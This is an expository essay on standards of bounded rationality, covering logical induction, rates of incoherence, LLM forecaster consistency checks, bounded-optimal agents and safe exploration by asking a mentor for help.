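Choosing the method with the fewest changes of mind does not carry over directly to theorems. By the same argument as for the emeralds, a method that always settles on the right answer about whether a sentence is a theorem, with at most one change of mind, can't say "theorem" before it sees a proof. A reasoner that applied this to every sentence, with "not a theorem" as its default, would price each sentence at $0 until its proof appeared, and so would fail the criterion. To learn from patterns in what gets proved, a reasoner has to expect some proofs that may never arrive, and so risk extra changes of mind.

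LIA already has a more generous limit on changes of mind, though. Suppose a trader puts all its money into a sentence when the price falls below 40 cents, and sells when it rises above 60. Its money grows by roughly half with each swing. If it starts with just under $1 and is tenth on LIA's list, the $6,144 ceiling on its money allows fewer than 25 such swings after it joins. For the hundredth trader, the number is below 200. The criterion alone implies only that the number of swings is finite.

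Learning theorists also have a definition of simplicity that doesn't depend on language, but it leaves too many ties to provide the natural order of traders that Rob wanted. It ranks hypotheses by repeatedly removing those that a finite amount of evidence could establish, and counts the ones that survive longest as the simplest. A blue emerald would establish when the colour changed, so the first round removes every hypothesis with a change and leaves "all emeralds are green" as the simplest. The removed hypotheses all tie, so the ranking doesn't determine whether a reasoner should give more weight to a change at emerald 5 or at emerald 10<sup>100</sup>. An order of traders would have to settle many such questions.

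A better parallel comes from Reichenbach's reply to the suggestion that a clairvoyant might predict better than induction. He answered that checking the clairvoyant's record would itself require induction. Gerhard Schurz developed this idea into "meta-induction", which averages the predictions of the available methods and gives more weight to those that have outperformed the average so far. In the long run it does as well as the best of them, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it also has worst-case bounds for the short run. With *K* methods and suitable scores between 0 and 1, its average shortfall after *n* predictions is at most √(K/n), which is 0.01 for ten methods and 100,000 predictions. Like LIA, Schurz's method combines many strategies into one, but his theorems cover only finitely many.

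Lin proposes the general principle that, in such cases, the best methods must meet the highest standard any method can meet. In the raven case, no method is guaranteed to find the truth by a fixed date, even assuming that no white raven stays hidden forever. Lin therefore looks for the strongest kind of convergence that is achievable.

Applied to unexploitability, this principle supports Kosoy's view that nobody should demand uniform convergence. It also supports Rob's view that the criterion is too weak, since LIA shows that a reasoner can also meet a definite ceiling for each trader. But Lin applies the principle only where there is a single highest achievable standard. There is no such standard here, because the weights must add up to 1, so lowering the ceiling for some traders raises it for others.

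## Measuring exploitability at a finite time

A ceiling on each trader's winnings applies to an entire endless run, so it doesn't measure how good a reasoner's beliefs are on a given day. A rival approach measures, as a number, how exploitable the beliefs are at that time. Neither the criterion nor the classical Dutch book test does this, because a reasoner can only pass or fail them.

### Degrees of incoherence

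Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, start from the best Dutch book that a bookie could make against the reasoner. The raw loss is not a good measure, because a bookie who doubles every bet doubles the loss while the reasoner's prices stay the same. They therefore divide the guaranteed loss by a measure of the stakes. The largest ratio that any set of bets can achieve is the *rate of incoherence*:

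$$\text{rate}=\max_{b}\;\frac{\min_{w}\sum_i b_i\,(w_i-p_i)}{\text{size of the bets}}.$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the reasoner's price for the *i*th claim, and b<sub>i</sub> is the number of $1 tickets that the bookie buys on it (negative if the bookie sells). The number w<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the claim is true in world *w* and 0 if it is false. If there is no Dutch book, the rate is zero.

Suppose a reasoner prices heads at 1/3 and tails at 1/3. A bookie who buys one ticket on each pays 67 cents and collects $1, a sure gain of 33 cents. If the size of the bets is the total number of tickets, the rate is 1/3 divided by 2, or 1/6. Unequal bets give a lower rate. For example, two tickets on heads and one on tails cost $1 and pay only $1 if the coin lands tails, so they guarantee no gain.

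One could also reasonably measure the stakes by the largest bet alone, or by adding up the most that the reasoner could lose on each bet taken separately. Schervish and colleagues consider six combinations in all, and the choice can reverse a ranking. The table applies three of them to the coin and to two other mistakes.

| The reasoner's prices | Total tickets | Largest bet | Most the reasoner could lose on each bet, added up |
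|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 each on heads and tails | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 1/12 on each face of a die | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.091 |
| 1 cent on "2+2=5" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

Each of the three mistakes is the worst under one of the measures. The last column gives a rate of 1 for "2+2=5" because the reasoner loses its whole cent, the most it could have lost. The rate would also be 1 at a price of 99 cents. For mistakes about logic and mathematics, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, divide the loss by the number of tickets instead, so the two prices get rates of 0.01 and 0.99.

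Counting total tickets also has a drawback, since only the worst Dutch book affects the result. A reasoner who makes the coin mistake about ten different coins gets 1/6, the same as one who makes it once. Under the largest-bet measure, the rate is ten times as high for ten coins as for one. How incoherent a reasoner is therefore depends on the measure, and none of the arguments for avoiding Dutch books seems to settle which measure to use.

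We can still use the rates to grade practices that nobody expects to be perfectly coherent. A statistician who tests every hypothesis at the 5% level, however noisy the data, in effect offers to buy bets on one hypothesis at 72 cents and sell them at 70. Schervish and colleagues calculate a rate of about 2.4% for that pair of trades. This inconsistency is smaller than the coin mistake by every measure in the table.

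### Why being closer is better

Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, argues that even people who can never be fully coherent benefit from being less incoherent, because less incoherent beliefs are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. According to Konek's summary of the strategy in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, any incoherent beliefs can be nudged towards coherence in a way that is guaranteed to make them both more accurate and less open to Dutch books.

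In the coin example, inaccuracy can be measured with the commonly used Brier score, which here adds up the squared difference between probability and truth (1 or 0) for the two claims. Prices of 1/3 and 1/3 score 4/9 + 1/9, or about 0.556, whichever way the coin lands. Moving both prices halfway to coherence, to 5/12, lowers the score to about 0.514 and cuts the rate of incoherence from 1/6 to 1/12. Moving them all the way, to 1/2, lowers the score to 0.5.

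But not every step towards coherence improves accuracy. Prices of 0.1 on heads and 0.9 on tails are coherent, but if the coin lands heads they score 1.62, far worse than the incoherent prices. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, therefore claim only that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. The argument gives a reasoner a reason to change its prices in those ways, but it doesn't show that a more coherent reasoner is better than a less coherent one.

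Under logical uncertainty, the reasoner may also be unable to tell which way to move a price. *Settling the Unsettled*, a commentary on Staffel's book, gives the example of an unproved theorem to which most people would understandably assign 0.5. The only coherent price is $1, so the rate of incoherence is 0.5. Raising the price is guaranteed to improve accuracy, but only someone who already knows that the sentence is a theorem can see this. A rate based on the day's plausible worlds would instead measure how far a reasoner is from relative coherence.

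Seidenfeld and colleagues keep the stricter definition and show that learning can reduce a reasoner's incoherence toward zero. Their example is a statistician who knows π only as 3.14159 and wants the sixth decimal. A random point in a circle lands inside the inscribed square with probability 2/π, or about 0.6366. The statistician treats this probability as unknown and updates on a series of random points by Bayes' theorem. These beliefs are always incoherent, since only one value is logically possible, but with probability 1 their rate of incoherence shrinks to zero. In the example, 10<sup>16</sup> points make the statistician more than 99.9% sure of the correct digit, 2. This result is also about a limit, but the speed is known from ordinary statistics, because the typical error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of points.

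### Tests of a stated size

A Dutch book exposes only prices that conflict with each other, so it cannot detect the error of a reasoner who consistently gives each remote digit of pi a 30% chance of being a 7, when only one in ten of those digits is a 7.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, define a finite test for mistakes of this kind. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates each patient's probability of surviving for five years. The board receives a patient's file and an outcome, which is either what actually happened or a random draw using the program's probability. The program passes if the board can't tell real outcomes from simulated ones.

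Formally, let *i* be a randomly chosen patient, o<sub>i</sub> the real outcome and õ<sub>i</sub> the simulated one. The predictions pass for a class of tests and a margin ε if every test *A* in the class satisfies

$$\Big|\Pr[A(i,o_i)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o_i)=1]\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

For the digits of pi, a very simple test returns "yes" whenever the outcome is a 7. It returns "yes" for 10% of the real outcomes and 30% of the simulated ones, a difference of 0.2, so the reasoner fails at any margin below 0.2.

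The contrast with the criterion is in the order of the quantifiers. Let *T* range over the efficient traders whose losses are bounded, and let *s* be the maximum size of a test:

$$\text{criterion: } \forall T\;\exists B\;\forall n\;\forall\,\mathbb{W}:\ \text{gain}\le B \qquad\quad \text{given } s \text{ and } \varepsilon\text{: } \forall A \text{ of size}\le s:\ \text{difference}\le\varepsilon$$

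The criterion allows a different ceiling *B* for each trader and doesn't specify its value. No reasoner can guarantee a single small ceiling for all efficient traders, because some of them have the answers to hard questions built in. Dwork and colleagues fix a single margin for all tests before anyone picks one. They can do this because the tests have limited size and the score is an average. In a population of a million, a test with one patient's outcome built in improves its score by at most one in a million.

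Dwork and colleagues also bound the size of the circuit needed to make predictions that pass. Suppose each test is a circuit with at most *s* logic gates that takes the prediction for the patient in question as an input. Then a circuit with on the order of s/ε² gates can make predictions that pass, however complicated the real process is. To build it, one starts with any predictions, finds a test that beats the margin, adjusts the predictions in the direction given by that test, and repeats until no such test remains. Tightening the margin ε from 5% to 1% multiplies the bound by 25.

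The bound on the program's size rises steeply if the tests can also query the program about other patients. For tests that make *q* queries, it is about s·q<sup>c/ε²</sup> gates, where *c* is a constant, and some growth like this is unavoidable under a plausible assumption about the difficulty of a counting problem on networks. Logical inductors have a similar problem, since no polynomial-time reasoner can withstand polynomial-time traders that run its program. Dwork and colleagues conclude that anyone who audits risk-prediction software for the courts should at least be able to query it.

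Predictions can pass even when they are far from the true probabilities. If half the patients are certain to survive, the other half are certain to die, and no feasible test can tell them apart, a prediction of 50% for everyone passes. Dwork and colleagues describe this as learning an incorrect model whose errors efficient inspection cannot detect. It is right to accept such predictions from a limited reasoner, and the criterion also accepts them for digits that the reasoner cannot predict.

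The test may not suit mathematics. It assumes that cases come at random from a fixed population, but the theorems a reasoner has yet to settle are usually harder than the ones it has already settled.

### Arbitrage against forecasters

Researchers already score language models by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against their forecasts. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to evaluate forecasts about events years away, whose accuracy nobody can check yet. They generated groups of logically related questions, such as a question and its negation, or two questions with their conjunction and disjunction. Each of ten logical rules had 500 groups, and most forecasters answered all 5,000 groups, with each question asked separately.

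To score a group, they calculated how much an arbitrageur could be sure of winning from an automated market that opened at the forecaster's probabilities and moved its prices as the arbitrageur traded. For a claim *x* and its negation, with forecasts *p* and *q*, the profit in dollars is

$$-2\ln\!\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\Big).$$

The coin prices of 1/3 and 1/3 would yield about 12 cents. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 yield about 1 cent, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 yield nearly 6 cents, even though both pairs have totals that differ from 1 by 0.1, because this market penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

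OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from prediction markets and 56% of the checks that only reworded a question. Across forecasters, average profit had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on the prediction-market questions and 0.49 on questions drawn from news articles, so the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The conditional probability check had the highest correlations, 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check was unreliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters who handled negation better were, if anything, less accurate.

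Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by replacing its answers with the ones the arbitrageur would bet on. This made GPT-4o-mini more consistent on the rules they used, but it did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. This result doesn't count against Staffel, because the guarantee covers the total error over a group of questions, and the corrected forecaster reports only one answer from the group. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to a true claim and 0.3 to its negation. Moving to the nearest coherent pair, 0.8 and 0.2, reduces the total squared error from 0.10 to 0.08 but raises the error on the claim itself from 0.01 to 0.04.

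Two years later, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, replaced the separate rules with a search for the best Dutch book against a whole set of answers. Their measure is the guaranteed profit divided by the total number of tickets, as in the first column of the earlier table. It equals the smallest *x* for which moving each price by at most *x* can make the whole set coherent. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they asked each of 15 models 14 questions about the range in which the stock's return would fall the next day.

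The rate ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, and the latter is worse than the rate from pricing heads and tails at 1/3 each. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the two rankings largely agreed (a rank correlation of 0.91). The rate also depended heavily on how the questions were asked, so a score of this kind describes a model together with a way of questioning it. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold, and a user's remark that "my gut says the probability is around 70%" was among the most damaging.

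### Hard to compute, easy to satisfy

Andrews and Sarkar could find the best Dutch book quickly because their set of possible outcomes was small. With four ranges per day, there are four outcomes for one day, 256 for four days and about 10<sup>36</sup> for sixty days. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes the same measure as a penalty for training AI models and notes that the computing time is polynomial in the number of events and outcomes. But the number of outcomes can double with every additional claim. In general, deciding whether a set of prices is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and someone applying this measure to a limited reasoner may be unable to compute it.

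One response is to limit the bookie as well. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, considers bookies who can combine at most *k* claims, and requires that none can guarantee a profit above ε per unit staked. For a fixed *k*, a computer can check this in polynomial time. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win and a reasoner prices each at 50 cents. No bookie who bets on only two of them can be sure of a profit. A bookie who sells a $1 ticket on all three collects $1.50 and pays out $1, a profit of 1/6 per unit staked. The result depends on how powerful the bookie is, just as the criterion depends on the choice of polynomial time, but *k* and ε are explicit.

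A second objection is that consistent beliefs can be consistently wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything passes three of their ten checks. This matters if people train models on the score. When Dragonevskiy trained small language models against a bookie, the bookie's profit from negations fell by two orders of magnitude, but half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration fixed this. Even so, a larger model with almost no measurable incoherence was close to certain about most of its answers.

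There is some evidence that improving accuracy improves consistency more reliably than the reverse. Andrews reports a 2025 finding by Chandak and colleagues that training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also reduced its consistency violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, even though the training did not target consistency.

The measures also don't reflect learning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence only as a precondition for testing whether language models update their beliefs properly. In the logical setting, the relatively coherent reasoner that is almost certain each remote digit is a 9 would have a rate of zero when judged by each day's plausible worlds, even if it never learned that it is usually wrong.

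Conversely, LIA would score very badly if the list of questions included every sentence. On any day, it prices some sentences and their negations both at zero, which gives a rate of 1/2, the worst possible for such a pair. Adding questions can never lower the rate, so someone has to choose which sentences to include.

### A gauge without a forecast

These measures seem clearly better than the criterion for judging an actual reasoner. The late-starting reasoner's false sums give it a rate of 0.99 on the first day, and finding that rate doesn't require guessing what its program will do later. The measures also distinguish a gap of 20 cents from a gap of one ten-thousandth of a cent, which the criterion treats alike if both are permanent.

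However, they do not supply the missing convergence rate. On day *n*, Eisenstat's trader checks a list of the first *n*² sentences and their negations. If one scores each sentence and its negation as a pair, the criterion implies that the worst score on the list approaches zero. The worst score on day 1,000 then measures how far the reasoner has got. A convergence rate would be a formula that limits the worst score on every later day, and no number of measurements can provide one. For LIA, the total-gain bound comes closer, because it limits how many days with a bad score can occur after the trader joins.

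Coherence also cannot replace what the criterion requires about patterns. A finite substitute would need at least two numbers: a rate of incoherence on a stated list of sentences, and a margin against tests of a stated size on claims already settled. A reasoner that did well on both would be consistent and would have learned the simple patterns in its past results. It might still not assign sensible probabilities to the next, harder theorems before their proofs arrived. The theorems about logical inductors address that problem, but only in the limit.

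## Standards that count the cost of thinking

A reasoner could do well on both consistency and tests of simple patterns by spending a year on a question that it had to answer within a minute. Neither the measures of exploitability nor the logical induction criterion takes that time into account or gives more weight to questions that matter for a decision. This is a large gap in a theory of bounded rationality, because a reasoner with limited computing power has to decide how to use that power.

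### Efficiency and relevance

Two of Garrabrant and colleagues' desiderata concern how much computation a reasoner uses. Desideratum 14 asks for an algorithm efficient enough to use in practice. Desideratum 15 asks it to concentrate on claims that matter for a decision, and to use only as much computation on them as it takes to make the right choice clear. They trace the second to Savage, who gave the example of a bet on a digit of pi that costs more to compute than the bet can pay.

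LIA is slow, but a faster logical inductor may exist. The failure on desideratum 15 comes from the criterion itself, which sets requirements for prices but not for how a reasoner chooses what to work on. Suppose someone wants to use LIA to estimate the probability of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It would help to concentrate on sentences that might imply or refute the conjecture, but Garrabrant and colleagues see no obvious way to steer LIA towards them. They imagine a separate program that manages the computing time. It would use a partly trained inductor to identify other facts that are probably related to the conjecture, and would sometimes train the inductor further. They call these ideas "purely speculative". The criterion would also not apply to the managing program, which would need a separate standard.

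MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, argues that a theory of this kind of uncertainty must include a rule for trading the quality of beliefs against the computation needed to form them. MacFie considers only questions that a program can settle, so a reasoner with unlimited computation could work out the answers. A simple approach is to set a limit on computation and look for the best method that stays within it.

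### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, apply this idea to agents. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end will choose the right move, but it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and lose on time. They therefore look for the best program instead of the best move. Let *M* be a machine, L<sub>M</sub> the set of programs it can run, and p(E) the probability that the agent will face environment *E*. Let V(l, M, E) be the value of everything that happens when program *l* runs on *M* in *E*. A *bounded-optimal* program is one that achieves

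$$\max_{l\in L_M}\;\sum_{E} p(E)\,V(l,M,E).$$

The formula needs no separate term for thinking time, because a program that takes too long gets worse results. At least one program can also always meet the standard. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> different programs, so at least one of them has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters.

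Russell and Subramanian analyze a machine that reads postcodes and has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three reading procedures, and the next letter arrives at a random moment within ten seconds.

| Procedure | Running time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 20% |
| B | 5 seconds | 50% |
| C | 7 seconds | 70% |

C is the most accurate, but it finishes in time for only 30% of letters, so it sorts 21% of all letters correctly. Running A and then B sorts 25% correctly. Only A finishes before the next letter arrives half the time, which yields 10% of letters sorted correctly, and B finishes too 30% of the time, which yields another 15%. B alone also sorts 25% correctly, and no program made from these procedures does better. In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence beat the best single network by about 7% on the same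 hardware at the most productive letter rate.

Bounded optimality satisfies desideratum 15 by definition, since a program that worked on irrelevant questions would do worse. It also avoids the objection about finite behaviour, because a program that acted on nonsense for its first 10<sup>100</sup> days would have a very low expected value in any environment where those days mattered.

### Faster machines and harder cases

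Russell and Subramanian concede that this standard may be too strict to allow many general results, so they also define a weaker one, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Let V\*(l, M, n) be the worst result that program *l* gets on machine *M* in any environment of complexity *n*, and let *kM* be the same machine made *k* times faster. Then *l* meets the weaker standard if

$$\exists k, n_0\;\;\forall l'\;\;\forall n>n_0:\quad V^*(l,kM,n)\;\ge\; V^*(l',M,n).$$

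If the program runs on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any rival does on the original machine, in every case beyond a certain difficulty.

This is a limit standard too. A program can behave absurdly in every case of complexity n<sub>0</sub> or less, and the definition puts no ceiling on n<sub>0</sub>. But it does limit how slow a program can be, because the same speed-up *k* has to work for all the harder cases. This excludes insertion sort. To sort a thousand items, insertion sort can need about 50 times as many comparisons as merge sort, which needs roughly n log<sub>2</sub> n. For a million items, the ratio is about 25,000. No constant speed-up can compensate for a ratio that keeps growing. Russell and Subramanian show that, for ordinary computing problems, their standard is equivalent to the usual notion of an optimal algorithm. The logical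 induction criterion has no equivalent of *k*, so one logical inductor could take ten times as long as another to learn one pattern, and 10<sup>100</sup> times as long to learn the next.

The constant *k* may still be huge. The exhaustive chess program might look acceptable if *k* could be 10<sup>50</sup>, and Russell and Subramanian say that they would be happy with a program of this kind "unless *k* were enormous". In practice, a proof that a program meets the standard often gives a value for *k*. They describe a program for an unknown deadline, which runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. If the real deadline is *t*, the first run that is long enough lasts less than 2*t*, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4*t* in total. On a machine four times faster, this program therefore does at least as well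 as one designed for the actual deadline.

### Choosing the problems and finding the program

The computer scientist Sanmay Das considers bounded optimality the right goal for designing agents, but raises two difficulties. The standard depends on which problems one expects the agent to face, and it isn't obvious how to choose them. Even after choosing them, finding the best program is usually intractable.

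MacFie points out that a program can always have the answer to a single question built in, so a theory has to consider a whole class of questions. For example, if the only question is the digit of pi in position 10<sup>100</sup>, the best program prints the right digit immediately. It is one of ten very short programs, and nobody knows which. MacFie also notes that if methods are judged by their worst case, the best one gives every claim a probability of one half, unless the reasoner can solve the problem exactly. Judging by the worst case therefore doesn't remove the need for probabilities.

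So the designer needs a probability distribution over problems. If the designer is also unsure of the answers, that distribution has to assign sensible probabilities to unproved claims, which is what logical induction was supposed to do. Bounded optimality therefore presupposes a partial solution to logical uncertainty.

The second difficulty arises even for the letter sorter, where the procedures are already written and only have to be arranged in sequence. Russell and Subramanian give fast methods for finding the best sequence when the deadlines follow certain simple distributions. For arbitrary distributions, they cite a proof by John Binder that any method that learns about the deadline only by looking up its probabilities may need exponentially many look-ups.

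One reply is that a designer can do this work once, on a larger computer, and the agent can then use the result for years. The designer may also settle for a nearly optimal program. Russell and Subramanian prove that if the designer learns each procedure to within ε of the best one with the same running time, and estimates its quality to within ε<sub>q</sub>, the finished program is probably within ε + 2ε<sub>q</sub> of the optimum. With errors of 1% and 0.5%, the shortfall is probably at most two percentage points. The guarantee needs only a finite amount of training, but it covers only simple programs that run a fixed sequence of procedures.

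### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld and colleagues describe bounded optimality as moving the decision from the agent to its designer. Their own criterion requires the agent itself to learn to make good decisions from experience. In round *t* the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward as e<sub>t</sub>, and receives r<sub>t</sub>, both between 0 and 1. A hypothesis *h* recommends an option and promises a reward h<sub>t</sub>. To satisfy the criterion, the agent has to meet two conditions.

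1. *No overestimation.* In the long run, its estimates are not too high on average:
$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t\le T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0.$$
2. *Coverage.* Take any efficiently computable hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds. There must be a set *M* of test rounds, in which the agent follows the hypothesis's recommendation, such that
$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t)\to-\infty$$
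as *T* runs through the rounds in which the hypothesis promises more.

The agent doesn't have to test hypotheses that stop promising more than it expects.

Suppose that in every round the agent can either take a sure amount x<sub>t</sub> or bet on a remote binary digit of pi, which pays $1 if the digit is 1. One hypothesis recommends the sure amount and promises exactly x<sub>t</sub>. The reward always matches this promise, so the agent's estimate can be below x<sub>t</sub> in only finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 49 cents. If the digits are unpredictable, tests of this hypothesis pay 50 cents on average, so the agent can't reject it forever either. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 49.9 cents, 49.99 cents and so on.

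The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the higher of 50 cents and the sure amount, x<sub>t</sub>. Since it must not overestimate, it also has to earn that much on average. It can do so only by betting when the sure amount is below 50 cents and declining when it is above, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If the sure amount alternates between 30 and 60 cents, the agent's average reward approaches 55 cents, compared with 45 cents from always taking the sure amount.

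Oesterheld and colleagues prove this more generally. Suppose one of the options in each round is a lottery with an efficiently computable average payoff μ<sub>t</sub>. The payoffs may come from a fixed calculation, as long as no method with the agent's own computing power can pick out an endless series of rounds where they average more or less than that. Then

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t\le T}(r_t-\mu_t)\ge 0,$$

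so in the long run the agent does at least as well as if it valued each lottery at its expected reward and always took it.

They acknowledge that this is a long-run result, and write that a theory of how best to use ten hours on a particular computer to solve any given problem "cannot exist". Their contrast with bounded optimality is fair. General agents of their kind are easier to design than boundedly optimal ones, but behave sensibly only in the limit.

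As with LIA, the construction is more informative than the criterion. Hypotheses bid for the right to make each decision. Each bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, which in the paper's example is 1/(n·i²) dollars for the *i*th hypothesis in round *n*. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, which is about $24 after a million rounds, so the average overestimate is at most about 0.002 cents per round.

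Such a small allowance makes learning very slow. Suppose the first hypothesis always delivers 60 cents, the tenth would always deliver $1, and the others promise nothing. The tenth hypothesis can't win until it has accumulated 60 cents, which takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> rounds. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) dollars also meets the requirements of the proof. It cuts the wait to about a thousand rounds but raises the limit on the average overestimate over a million rounds to about a third of a cent. The criterion accepts agents with either allowance, though most people would prefer the one with the larger allowance.

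### Losses that cannot be undone

A logical inductor can recover from absurd prices on the 23rd day because its losses are imaginary. An agent that acted on those prices might suffer a real loss from which it could never recover, and a standard that ignores every finite loss would ignore that one too. The objection about finite behaviour is therefore more serious for agents than for forecasters.

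Agents also have to take risks to learn. The deductive process outputs the same theorems whatever prices a forecaster posts, but an agent usually sees only the result of the option it chose. Scott Garrabrant's forum post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that can take $5 or $10 and uses a logical inductor to predict the result of each choice. A wealthy trader bets that taking the $10 would turn out worse. The bet is void unless the agent takes the $10, so the agent takes the $5 and the trader never loses money. The natural fix is for the agent to try every option at random now and then, but Garrabrant warns that this could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. If each of a thousand decisions includes a fatal option that the agent tries with 1% probability, its chance of surviving them all is about 0.004%.

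Oesterheld and colleagues' agents face a similar danger. If a hypothesis recommends the most dangerous option and always promises $1, an agent that expects less has to keep testing it. The tests can become very rare, because the criterion sets no schedule. If an agent runs them in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each carries a 1% risk of destruction, it has a 94% chance of surviving a million rounds. But an agent that postpones all its tests until round 10<sup>100</sup> also meets the criterion, and it would learn nothing from them in practice.

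The criterion is also explicitly myopic, since it is based only on the reward for the current decision. If an early test ruins the agent, so that every later option gives no reward, the auction still satisfies both conditions, because the proof holds for any sequence of rewards.

Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem by itself. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a standard for agents that care about future rewards. In its strong form, it requires that in every environment whose probabilities a program can compute,

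$$V^*(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1}.$$

Here h<sub><t</sub> is everything that has happened before time *t*, V<sup>π</sup> is the value of the agent's policy from then on, and V\* is the value of the best policy from then on. An agent that has fallen into a trap meets this standard, because the best policy would do no better from inside the trap.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning unable to bring about its own destruction. They assume that the agent's actual environment does not offer nearly maximal rewards forever.

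1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely often. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen, but in which one more attempt would bring maximal rewards forever. The agent would miss them, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there. It therefore has to try everything again and again.
2. If opportunities for destruction keep coming up, one of the things it tries again and again has at least some fixed chance ε of destroying it. Its chance of surviving *m* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which shrinks to zero.

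One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He did not meet the standard because he never tried it.

### Weighing the risk or asking for help

Standards based on expected value don't have this defect. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the value of a program depends on the whole history it produces, so a crash in the first minute counts in full. The letter sorter doesn't illustrate this, because it starts afresh with each letter. An agent that uses Bayes' theorem to maximise expected reward can likewise decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk.

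In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. The agent discounts rewards by 10% per step. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1%, and the agent does best never to try it again. The agent may miss out on higher rewards, so it isn't asymptotically optimal, but its choice is reasonable.

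Whether such an agent is safe depends on its initial probabilities. In the forum discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a commenter asked why the paper didn't simply recommend Bayesian agents. The reply was that one can say little about how much a Bayesian agent will explore, and that a "parent" could help it. Cohen and colleagues design an agent that lets a mentor explore for it. The agent hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. This guarantee is also asymptotic, but the mentor now decides whether to run dangerous experiments, so the agent's safety depends on the mentor avoiding them.

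Later work gives more definite guarantees. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs together. This is much stricter than requiring a low average risk, since an average risk of one in a thousand makes survival practically impossible over a million rounds. They show that in general an agent must either ask a mentor for help constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough that an agent could learn it in a setting where mistakes are harmless, the agent can also learn it safely where mistakes are catastrophic, while asking for help less and less often.

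*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also seek high rewards. In its example, one of two unlabelled actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, so no unaided agent can be sure of choosing correctly. The paper's agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and applies what it learns to similar ones. Its total reward is compared with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so the comparison includes all the reward lost by falling into a trap.

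The agent's total shortfall after *T* rounds grows at most roughly like T<sup>(2d+1)/(2d+2)</sup>, where *d* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks at a known but slow rate. Cutting the bound on this average to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds if *d* is 1, and 10<sup>22</sup> times as many if *d* is 10.

In the example of the two unlabelled actions, an agent that can't tell the actions apart isn't irrational if it picks the wrong one, so any standard should tolerate some irreversible losses. But asymptotic optimality also allows an agent to take the fatal action after a mentor has told it which one is fatal.
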